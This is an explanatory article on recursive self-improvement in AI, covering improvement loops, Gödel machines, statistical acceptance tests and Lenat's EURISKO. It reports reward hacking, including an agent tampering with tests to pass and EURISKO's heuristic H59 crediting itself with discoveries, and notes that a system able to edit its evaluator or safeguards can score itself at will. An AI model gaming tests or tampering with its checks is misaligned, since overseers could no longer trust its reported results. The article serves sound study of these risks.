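# Recursive self-improvement in proposed general AI architectures: mechanisms and safety questions

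## What is recursive self-improvement, and which parts of a system can it change?

In recursive self-improvement, a system changes itself in a way that also improves how it makes later changes. The idea belongs to thinking about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. It goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades, it was mostly theorists who studied the idea. That changed with large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, because they can write code, including the code of the software around them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, all from 2024 or later and 74 per cent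 from 2026. Nearly all describe something more modest than what Good had in mind, and people disagree about which of these systems count as recursively self-improving.

### The loop

Most designs share a loop of four steps. First, a part of the system called the improver proposes a change. Second, an evaluator (a test, a score or a proof check) measures the change's effect. Third, a rule accepts or rejects the change. Fourth, if the change is accepted, the system installs it. The changed version, called the successor, replaces the current one and enters the next round.

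An agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions and using tools. A coding agent that repairs software bugs, for example, has a language model and a scaffold. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. The scaffold, which many authors call the harness, is the code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. Suppose the agent repairs 90 of the 200 bugs in a practice set. The improver reads the logs of the failures, finds that the agent often edits the wrong file, and proposes a new search tool. With the tool, the agent repairs 97 bugs. The tool stays because the rule is to keep any change that raises the score.

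Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where "better" means whatever some evaluator measures. They trace the field's typical failures to this dependence on the evaluator. For example, an agent could also score 97 on those 200 bugs by tampering with the tests until they passed. This is reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. A partial remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks or scores the system could not see during its improvement. Evaluators also vary in strength. The survey ranks them from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's own opinion of its work, and the strongest demonstrated gains come where the checks are strongest.

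A person or program also has to decide whether to accept each change. A person may review every change, but in the papers that Chen and colleagues collected, a program more often decides while people audit the results and control what gets deployed. Loops with no human review are rare.

The last step, installation, is easy to overlook. Our coding agent could instead try ten repairs for every bug, run the tests and submit the best one. It would do better and use more computation, but the agent itself would not change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates gains from extra computation, which typically do not last, from gains from changes to the system's state, such as its prompts, memory or weights. Only a lasting change gives the next round something to build on, although the winning repairs could later serve as training examples.

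Anthropic runs a small version of the first three steps on every Claude model it releases. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe the test in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Favaro and Clark point out, and it doesn't indicate how much faster real training could become. People also set the goal and the measure in advance. The fourth step is missing because the test doesn't change Claude itself.

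### Learning, self-improvement and recursion

The coding agent can improve in several ways, only one of which is recursive. If engineers train its model on thousands of repaired bugs, the agent improves through ordinary learning, because the weights change while the training rule stays the same.

Adding the search tool was self-improvement because the system proposed and installed a change to itself. But if the improver is a separate script with a fixed prompt and a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed while other parts of the system change), it stays the same however good the agent becomes at repairing bugs. In strict recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the improver. For example, it can rewrite how the script reads failure logs or picks which idea to try, then use the new version to make the next proposal.

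Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey centred on robotics, supply a notation for this. Let Aₖ be the agent in round k, ξₖ the experience it gathers in that round, and Φₖ the improvement process: the reward code, task generators, training pipeline and verifiers that form and accept changes. In these symbols, self-improvement under a fixed process is

Aₖ₊₁ = Φ(Aₖ, ξₖ)

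and the recursive case is

(Aₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Aₖ, ξₖ).

They also require that the changed process Φ make the next improvement better than a frozen copy of the old process would. For the coding agent, testing this would mean starting two runs from the same version, using the old script to propose changes in one and the new script in the other, and comparing the gains. Few of the systems that Dong and colleagues reviewed make a recursive update at all.

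If the language model that repairs bugs also writes the proposals, the improver and the system it improves are hard to separate, because any change to the model's weights affects both, for better or worse. Several designs deliberately use the agent's code as the improver. The oldest that Dong and colleagues cite is the Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

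Chen and colleagues instead base their main distinction on the evaluator. In their terms, bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. A coding agent that rewrites its own improver but is still scored on the same 200 bugs could therefore count as recursive under the other survey's definition and bounded under theirs. I think this disagreement matters because a fixed evaluator lets people check whether round 50 beat round 1.

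### What a design can rewrite

Designs differ in which layer of the system they open to change.

| Layer | What it contains | A change in the coding agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The code, prompts and tools around the model, including whole modules such as a planner | Add a search tool, or rewrite the rule for when to stop |
| Memory | Stored records, notes or skills that the agent writes during its work and reads later | Save a note that a certain library fails after an upgrade |
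| Weights | The trained numbers inside the model | Train on the agent's own successful repairs |
| Development process | Everything a laboratory does to produce its next model | Write training code for the model that will replace this one |

The scaffold is the easiest layer to inspect because people can read it. The agent can read it too, which is why Chen and colleagues call scaffold rewriting the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. They count memory as part of the scaffold, as do Dong and colleagues, but memory deserves separate treatment because an agent adds to it during ordinary work, often without anyone deciding that the system should change. A change to the weights is spread across a vast number of values that nobody can simply read. At the level of the development process, a model doesn't have to change itself, because it can help build the model that replaces it.

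Most designs keep the evaluator, the computing budget and the goal fixed. The reason is clearest for the evaluator, because an agent that can edit its own evaluator can give itself any score. Of the 1,250 papers, 318 are about improving evaluators, but in most of this work people still audit the outcome. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better" the most consequential case on their map, and they found little work on it.

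The computing budget stays fixed because it belongs to people who decide how to use it. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, points out that research leaders choose which projects get resources. He doubts that any company would give models billions of dollars' worth of computing to run experiments entirely on their own. The system's goal gets the least attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification takes the goal as given and has no place to record whether it is still the right one.

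### From Good's argument to seed AI

Good's 1965 paper begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

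Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), for example, ends the passage just before it. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge included it in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

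Good's argument includes almost no detail about mechanism. It starts with a machine that is already above human level and designs other machines. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how hard each further design step is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, started instead with a machine much weaker than its programmers. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) used "seed AI" for a self-improving AI that would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave a fuller account and defined seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", a definition people still quote.

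The 2002 text divides any improving process into an improver and the content it acts on. Evolution acting on the genes of early humans and human brains acting on a growing stock of culture are both weakly self-improving processes, because the content builds on itself while the improver stays roughly constant. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content directly increase the improver's intelligence. Dong and colleagues make much the same distinction 24 years later, between a fixed Φ and a changing one.

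Yudkowsky expected the feedback to have little effect at first. A young seed AI would work on small parts of itself, using clear performance metrics supplied by its programmers, who would contribute far more than it did. At one intermediate stage, the AI would do a significant portion of the work, but progress would still depend almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. Anthropic was in a similar position in May 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged and, by Anthropic's account, people were still better at choosing which problems mattered.

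However, a mature seed AI would use a different mechanism from many current coding loops. It would be able to connect an abstract understanding of intelligence to its own thinking, and its thinking to its source code. For that it needs a good self-model, a representation of its own code, abilities or future behaviour. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that observes which rules of thumb it uses, in which contexts and with what results, and then shifts computing power towards the useful ones. Many current coding loops need much less than this, because they try a change and keep it if the score goes up.

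### Three uses of the term

Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it so inconsistently. They write that everyone agrees it refers to models' abilities feeding back into how models improve, but people disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

Some people count any AI contribution to improving AI as recursive self-improvement. METR's researchers attribute this view to Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison holds a similar view, explaining the term as "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison, 2026). By that standard, recursive self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*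 (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. Lambert, in Interconnects, requires that the loop be closed, that each model yield bigger improvements than the last, and that the process continue without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to prevent all three, and proposes the term "lossy self-improvement" for what remains. Economists can express the strength of such feedback as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If a one per cent gain in model capability raised the rate of algorithmic progress by half a per cent, the elasticity would be 0.5. METR's researchers consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. They ask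 whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" in its most demanding sense, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay, they wrote that "we are not there yet". Clark sometimes uses the term more broadly. Cunningham reports that in the same month Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI laboratories' own productivity rises at a compounding rate.

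Whether a development counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development. ABC News explained that this meant Claude could complete most of such a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. That is recursive self-improvement if any feedback counts, but not if the definition requires autonomy. If the definition requires acceleration, the figure is weak evidence either way, because it measures a share of the work rather than the rate of progress. A process can also meet one of the two stricter standards, autonomy and acceleration, without meeting the other. A laboratory with people involved in every important decision might speed up year after year, while a fully automatic loop might run indefinitely for tiny gains.

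### What counts as the "self"

All these definitions assume that we can identify what is improving. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. Each loop needs a signal of quality, which someone or something has to generate and revise when it stops being useful. If people do this, a description of the model alone leaves out part of the system. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished human papers. The agents could build the engineering around an experiment, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start over.

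Anthropic's pitch to investors in November 2026 fits the objection rather well. In a video that Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally capable model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units do the work of 100. Brown expects Claude to find such multipliers entirely by itself as the company approaches recursive self-improvement. For now, the system that improves from one round to the next is the whole company, including its researchers, its capital, four families of chips and Claude. Lambert makes the related point in Interconnects that the models work inside organisations where people are the bottleneck on resources.

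One way to define the "self" in self-improvement is to include whatever the system can change. Dong and colleagues do this for robots, whose bodies they count as part of the agent because the agent can choose or redesign them. By the same rule, a coding agent's scaffold is part of the self if the agent can rewrite it, but the company's chip supply is not. This boundary can move. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which models build their successors, the pace depends on computing power, and people at Anthropic work mostly on oversight and verification. Until then, evidence about a company, such as a rise in its output per engineer, is distinct from evidence about an agent, such as a coding agent's higher score after it rewrites its scaffold.

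## How would a machine rewrite itself only when it can prove the change is good?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides which rewrites to accept, but only after proving that the change is good. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, but its rule for accepting changes is far stricter than "keep whatever raises the score", and some researchers are now trying to preserve as much of that rule as they can without the proofs.

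### The parts of the machine

The machine runs two programs side by side. The problem solver does the useful work, such as controlling a robot, and can be any existing algorithm, even a mediocre one. The proof searcher looks for ways to improve the whole machine. It generates a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog, and tries to prove that running it would be beneficial. In the four-step loop, the proof searcher is the improver and the proof check is the evaluator. Both are stored in memory that a rewrite can alter.

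To prove anything about itself, the machine needs a formal description to reason from. Its hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory from one time step to the next. Environment axioms, which can be probabilistic, restrict how the outside world can respond to the machine's outputs. Other axioms define the costs of computation, the rewards and the overall utility function. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, and axioms that describe its own initial code. A program can contain a complete description of itself, just as some programs can print their own source code.

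The searcher builds proofs by running short programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, delete a line to save memory, or copy the current contents of part of memory into the proof as a time-stamped fact. These four operations are the only way to change the proof, so no invalid step can be added.

### The target theorem

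Schmidhuber's standard utility function is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T. If s is the machine's state and Env the state of its environment at time t, then

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where r is the reward at each step and E is the expected value given what the axioms say about the world. A single bit of memory, the switchbit, determines whether the candidate rewrite runs. The searcher has to prove an inequality of this form, the target theorem:

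u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 0), Env(t₁)].

The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". In words, switching to the new code at time t₁ gives higher expected utility than keeping the old code, which would continue working and searching for other rewrites.

Once the searcher has a proof, a checking routine makes sure that t₁ has not already passed. It then sets the switchbit to 1, waits for t₁ and hands control to the candidate. Under the initial code, a candidate can run only in this way. The theorem has to specify a time because checking and switching take time, and the proof must hold for the machine's state when it switches.

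### Why an accepted rewrite counts as globally optimal

A system that accepts every improvement can get stuck. It might install a decent rewrite that deletes the searcher, when the searcher would have found a much better one an hour later. The target theorem guards against this because it states that switching now is worth more than keeping the old code, and the value of keeping the old code includes the value of any rewrites it would later find. If waiting is better, the inequality is false, and a searcher reasoning from true axioms can't prove it.

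Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, running an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative, provided that the machine can express its utility function formally and its axioms are consistent. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already contains this comparison, so the difficulty lies in proving a target theorem.

The left-hand side also covers the future, because it includes everything the successor will do, including every rewrite it will make. Dong and colleagues require a changed improvement process to outperform a frozen copy of the old one, whereas a Gödel machine would have to prove that the new process is better before making the change. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine doesn't need a separate level for improving its improver, another for improving that, and so on, because one proof covers them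 all. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes such proofs hard to obtain when the successor will also act on proofs.

The claim that a rewrite is "globally optimal" is weaker than it sounds. The theorem compares a rewrite only with waiting, so it excludes better programs that the searcher would never reach in the machine's lifetime. The claim also depends on the axioms, which can be consistent with each other and still describe the world wrongly, in which case a valid proof could lead to a harmful rewrite. And "optimal" means optimal according to the utility function. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment that rewards the machine for repeating one action as fast as possible, where the machine might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. A machine could also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the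 current one.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to extend the theorem to a scheme for introspective self-improvement by proving the scheme equivalent to the Gödel machine. Such an equivalence would carry over both the theorem's guarantee and its conditions, mainly that every change must be preceded by a certified proof.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and earns one point per task. Each task takes 100 steps, 40 of them in a slow subroutine. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install would halve the subroutine's time, cutting each task to 80 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the machine does no tasks until it has proved that this rewrite is good, and that no other rewrite is worth finding.

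| Steps spent finding the proof | Further tasks if it switches | Further tasks if it keeps the old code |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11,237 | 9,000 |
| 300,000 | 8,737 | 7,000 |
| 996,000 | 37 | 40 |

A machine that never searched for a proof would complete 10,000 tasks. If it instead searched and found a proof after 100,000 steps, the faster subroutine would save more time than the search took, and the machine would complete 1,237 more tasks, but if it found the proof after 300,000 steps, it would complete 1,263 fewer. The machine comes out ahead only if search and installation together take fewer than 200,000 steps.

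The machine should still switch in the 300,000-step case, because it has already used those steps and the target theorem compares only the two futures, 8,737 tasks against 7,000. The theorem is false only in the last row, where too little time remains to make up for the time installation takes. So a Gödel machine's guarantee covers each switch from the moment it happens, but not whether searching for proofs was a good use of time. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change how it divides its time between solving and searching, and calls this one of the simplest possible rewrites, but the machine needs a proof for that too.

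Without the assumption that no other rewrite is worth finding, waiting can be better than switching. For example, after 100,000 steps the searcher might have the 80-step rewrite, which would delete the searcher, when another 50,000 steps of searching would turn up a rewrite that cuts a task to 50 steps. The machine would complete 16,980 tasks by waiting and 11,237 by switching now, so the target theorem for the 80-step rewrite is false. To accept that rewrite legitimately, the machine would have to prove that its own search would not make any such discovery.

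Some cases are easier because, as Schmidhuber points out, the machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. For instance, doubling the speed of a subroutine inside the proof searcher is almost certain to be worth the brief installation time, whatever the exact benefit. He also suggests a relaxed target theorem with "≥" in place of ">", which permits any change that is provably no worse than making no change.

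### Why nobody has built a complete one

The hardest thing to supply is a formal model of the real world. To prove that the coding agent's new search tool is useful, a Gödel machine would need axioms about the bugs that people will submit next year and about how the agent's language model will respond to them. Schmidhuber responds to doubts about uncertainty by saying that the axioms can include probability theory, and that researchers regularly prove results about random processes. This fairly answers the objection that proof and uncertainty don't mix, but it doesn't supply the model of the world. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) identify the same practical difficulty in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, writing that people can rarely obtain either the model or the proof for complex learning systems.

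Search also takes a lot of computation. The initial searcher works in phases, and each phase doubles the total time available. Within each phase, longer proof techniques get smaller shares of the time. Schmidhuber proves that this method is slower than the best proof technique by at most a constant factor, however hard the proofs become, but the constant can be enormous. In a language with 10 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps per second, 10²⁰ steps take more than 3,000 years. The machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce the constant, which Schmidhuber considers a major advantage over earlier designs with a fixed searcher. However, it must first use the slow searcher to prove that the rewrite is good. Better theorem provers would speed up this search, but they wouldn't supply the missing axioms.

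Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass over some good rewrites. A realistic machine would also pass over those whose proofs don't fit within its time and memory. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, he argues, where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". I don't find that persuasive, since engineers regularly improve software without proving anything. They try a change, measure the result and undo the change if the result disappoints. A Gödel machine in its original form has to reject improvements that programmers would accept after testing.

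Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, went furthest towards an implementation. They found the original utility function, a sum over future time steps, awkward to program. They replaced the time steps with a continuation, which is an explicit representation of the instructions the program is about to execute. The target theorem then compares a continuation that waits until a set time and runs the rewrite with one that carries on as usual. They suggested that one way to settle the comparison was to run both on a copy of the machine's state until the answer is clear or the deadline passes.

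Steunebrink also built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and modify its own source code, its variables and the list of procedures it is currently executing. On an ordinary desktop computer, code could start such an inspection at any of about 50 million points per second. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he said he considered self-inspection solved. He was still working on encoding the system's operating rules in a form it could reason about, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would cope, because they normally work on the assumption that their subject doesn't change, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove facts about running code that includes the prover.

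Steunebrink and Schmidhuber showed that a program can read and change its own code at almost any moment, but they did not show that it can find a proof worth acting on. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he wasn't too optimistic about programming an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting for it to take off. He added that AI systems might need supervision, tests and correction while they grow.

### Evidence in place of proof

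One response is to drop the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after the Gödel machine, edits its own code and judges the edits by benchmark results. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes systems of this kind as making benchmark gains "without proof obligations".

Wu and colleagues take a middle position with their Statistical Gödel Machine, which accepts a change only when test results meet a preset limit on the risk of error. The improver can use any development data to choose a candidate. The system then freezes the candidate and the current version, draws fresh test cases and scores both versions on each. It installs the candidate only if a change with no real benefit would have had at most a small probability, α, of scoring so well.

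The coding agent shows how much this differs from keeping every change that raises the score. It went from 90 to 97 repaired bugs out of 200. Suppose the new version repaired 12 bugs that the old one had missed and failed on 5 that the old one had repaired. If the search tool made no difference, each of these 17 bugs would be equally likely to favour either version, and 12 or more would favour the new one about 7 per cent of the time. That is above the α of 5 per cent, so the system rejects the tool. The 200 bugs also weren't fresh, because the improver had already read their failure logs.

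The guarantee is also much weaker than Schmidhuber's, because it covers only a higher average score on one specified evaluation. It leaves out the future effects of a change, including any better candidate the system might have found by waiting, and it doesn't limit rare disasters. The evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget must also be off limits to the system. Wu and colleagues say their method permits changes within that boundary and not "unrestricted rewriting of its own verifier", whereas a Gödel machine could rewrite its verifier, given a proof.

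### Sharing the error budget

A 5 per cent risk of accepting a bad change is tolerable for a single test, but a self-improving system may test hundreds of changes and then build on any mistake it accepts. If 50 worthless changes each face an independent test at 5 per cent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit, δ, on the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, and divide it among all the tests. If test k gets the share αₖ and the shares add up to no more than δ, then the total risk is no more than δ. This holds even when earlier results influence later proposals, provided that each test is valid given everything that came before it. One suitable division is

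αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)].

These shares add up to δ over an endless series of tests, because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and the intermediate terms cancel. With δ at 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second about 0.83 per cent, the tenth 0.045 per cent and the fiftieth 0.002 per cent. Failed tests use up their shares too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

Smaller shares demand more evidence. For a simple test with a fixed number of cases, Wu and colleagues show that a real improvement of size μ will pass with probability at least 1 − β if the number of cases n satisfies

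n > (2/μ²)(√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

The coding agent's apparent gain was 3.5 percentage points, so μ = 0.035. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of that size, the formula gives about 16,600 bugs on the first test, 26,700 on the tenth and 34,000 on the fiftieth, compared with 200 in the practice set. More efficient tests can use fewer cases, but small gains still take many cases to confirm, and in a mature system most gains may be small. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a fixed ceiling on how strongly any one test can favour a change, the expected number of changes accepted under a budget of this kind is finite, so the system would eventually stop changing.

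They tested the method on a real learning system, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. The improver could propose further training at lower learning rates. The first candidate gained 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 random draws from the confirmation images, and the system installed it. The second candidate, trained further from the first, scored 0.4 points higher in development but 0.02 points lower in confirmation, so the system rejected it. The method worked as intended, but two decisions are too few to show whether the error limit holds over a long run. Wu and colleagues first posted the work in October 2025, and their revised text treats the longer learning runs as exploratory because the statistical evidence for the changes accepted in them remains unresolved.

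They also tested the shared budget in thousands of simulated histories. In one numerical task, 76.5 per cent of histories that relied on a quick screening test accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. None of the 2,000 histories with the shared budget did, but they needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5 per cent test on each change, with no shared budget, also made no errors, and it needed fewer evaluations than the shared budget and ended with a very slightly higher score. In a separate set of simulations, the shared budget reduced errors from between 3 and 4 per cent of histories to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and it missed a larger number of useful changes.

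### Limiting the share of bad changes

If "never accept a useless change" is too strict, a system could instead limit the share of bad changes among those it accepts. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method called TRUST that limits the "false evolution rate", the expected proportion of accepted updates that make performance worse by at least a chosen margin. Accepting more good updates leaves more room for error, since one bad update in ten is a smaller proportion than one in two.

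In their experiments, Gao and colleagues set the limit at 30 per cent over 30 rounds. Before any adjustment, that allows a test level of 1 per cent in the first round, rising to 5 per cent once the system has accepted four updates, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine's shares only shrink. A language model also reads the history and moves more of the budget to promising candidates. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the total stays fixed and the method sets each share before it receives the new results.

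Gao and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on agents that rewrote their own scaffolds, using two language models and three benchmarks of question answering and programming. The greedy rule accepted any update with a higher validation score, and on average 45.59 per cent of the updates it accepted were not improvements. For TRUST, the figure was 2.78 per cent. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's rule together accepted three updates across all the runs, which is roughly what one would expect from the sample-size formula with only 200 validation examples.

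The difference in final performance was much smaller. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, TRUST gained 24.8 percentage points and the greedy rule 23.6, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six. A rule that tested each update separately, with no budget across rounds, gained 22.4. The clearer benefit of TRUST was stability, as its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with almost 5 for the greedy rule. That could matter a good deal in a system people use while it changes.

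The formal guarantee is looser than these results. Gao and colleagues set the margin at 10 percentage points, so they prove only that, on average, no more than 30 per cent of accepted updates lose 10 points or more. Even this depends on an assumption about how much repeated use of the same validation examples inflates new candidates' scores, and they have no method for estimating that effect from data. Their experiments also keep the improver fixed, so strictly speaking they test self-improvement without recursion. A system that also rewrote its improver could become better at finding changes that suit the validation set, which would make the assumption about inflated scores less likely to hold.

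## How do cognitive architectures for general AI plan to change themselves?

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies what kinds of memory, reasoning, attention and learning a system has, and how they fit together. Several research groups have designed such systems out of explicit parts, such as rules, graphs and small predictive models, which a person can read one at a time. They hope the system can also read these parts and improve itself by replacing them piece by piece, without first proving, as a Gödel machine must, that each replacement is worthwhile.

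Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, seriously tried the idea two decades before the Gödel machine. He conceived a program called EURISKO in 1976 and published its main results in 1983.

### EURISKO: heuristics that edit heuristics

Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. One of them defined a new concept wherever two existing concepts partly overlapped, and it led AM to the prime numbers. But AM could not produce powerful new heuristics for the fields it reached, and its progress stalled. To fix this, Lenat made heuristics themselves a subject for the program to study.

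Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a program that stores its knowledge as units, which are records with labelled slots. A unit can describe a mathematical function, a spaceship's gun or a heuristic, and its slots hold details such as a definition, a creator and a "worth" of up to 1,000. Since heuristics are units too, heuristics can act on heuristics without special machinery. Changes start from a ranked list of tasks called an agenda. The program takes the top task, runs the heuristics that apply to it, and reviews what they achieved and how much time they used.

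One of Lenat's examples shows the whole cycle. A heuristic called H12 had a long record of success, and another heuristic scheduled anything with such a record for generalisation. To carry out the task, a further heuristic replaced an AND with an OR in the test that H12 used to pick out situations where it might apply. The new version flagged many more situations but was useful in no more of them than the original, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another banned generalising that kind of test at all, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these bans were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The first ban and a variant of the second became permanent.

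EURISKO's self-modification was recursive in the strict sense, because the program changed the rules it would use to make later changes. Lenat also wanted EURISKO to rewrite its control code, the loop that picks tasks and runs heuristics. He stored the loop as units for that purpose, but reports that the program's attempts to modify it "always resulted in bugs".

EURISKO's best-known success came in the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, where players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 units describing the game. The program used 1,300 hours of computing time to simulate battles, compare winning fleets with losing ones and turn the differences into design rules. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's 96 ships were mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and they won the 1981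 national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982. A heuristic from the first year, which favoured nearly but not quite extreme designs, helped produce the second fleet, so at least some of what the program had learned about design carried over to a new problem.

Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent. After every 12 hours or so of running, he read through its output, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament,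 not design real warships.

EURISKO's results in other domains were mixed. It did well at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where roughly one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. In mathematics, it considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new ones specific to set theory or number theory. When working on its own code, it learned to replace one equality test with a faster, stricter one. Most of these replacements broke something, but a few were improvements.

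### The heuristic that took the credit

One early heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of almost 999, but Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see what it did so well. After watching it closely, they found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early case of reward hacking, which also occurs in current agents.

Lenat found such tricks particularly hard to prevent because heuristics with full access to EURISKO's code could also access any safeguard he put there. He eventually added a small layer of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. According to another heuristic, all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, EURISKO deleted that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem.

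### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat had expected that a program able to discover mathematical concepts could discover heuristics by the same method. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown explain that this was much harder than it had seemed, and that it depended crucially on how the program represented its knowledge. AM wrote its concepts as short pieces of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. But a heuristic could take more than a page of Lisp, and a small change to it nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat therefore split each heuristic into dozens of specialised slots. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, useful new heuristics began to appear. EURISKO also learned to define new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

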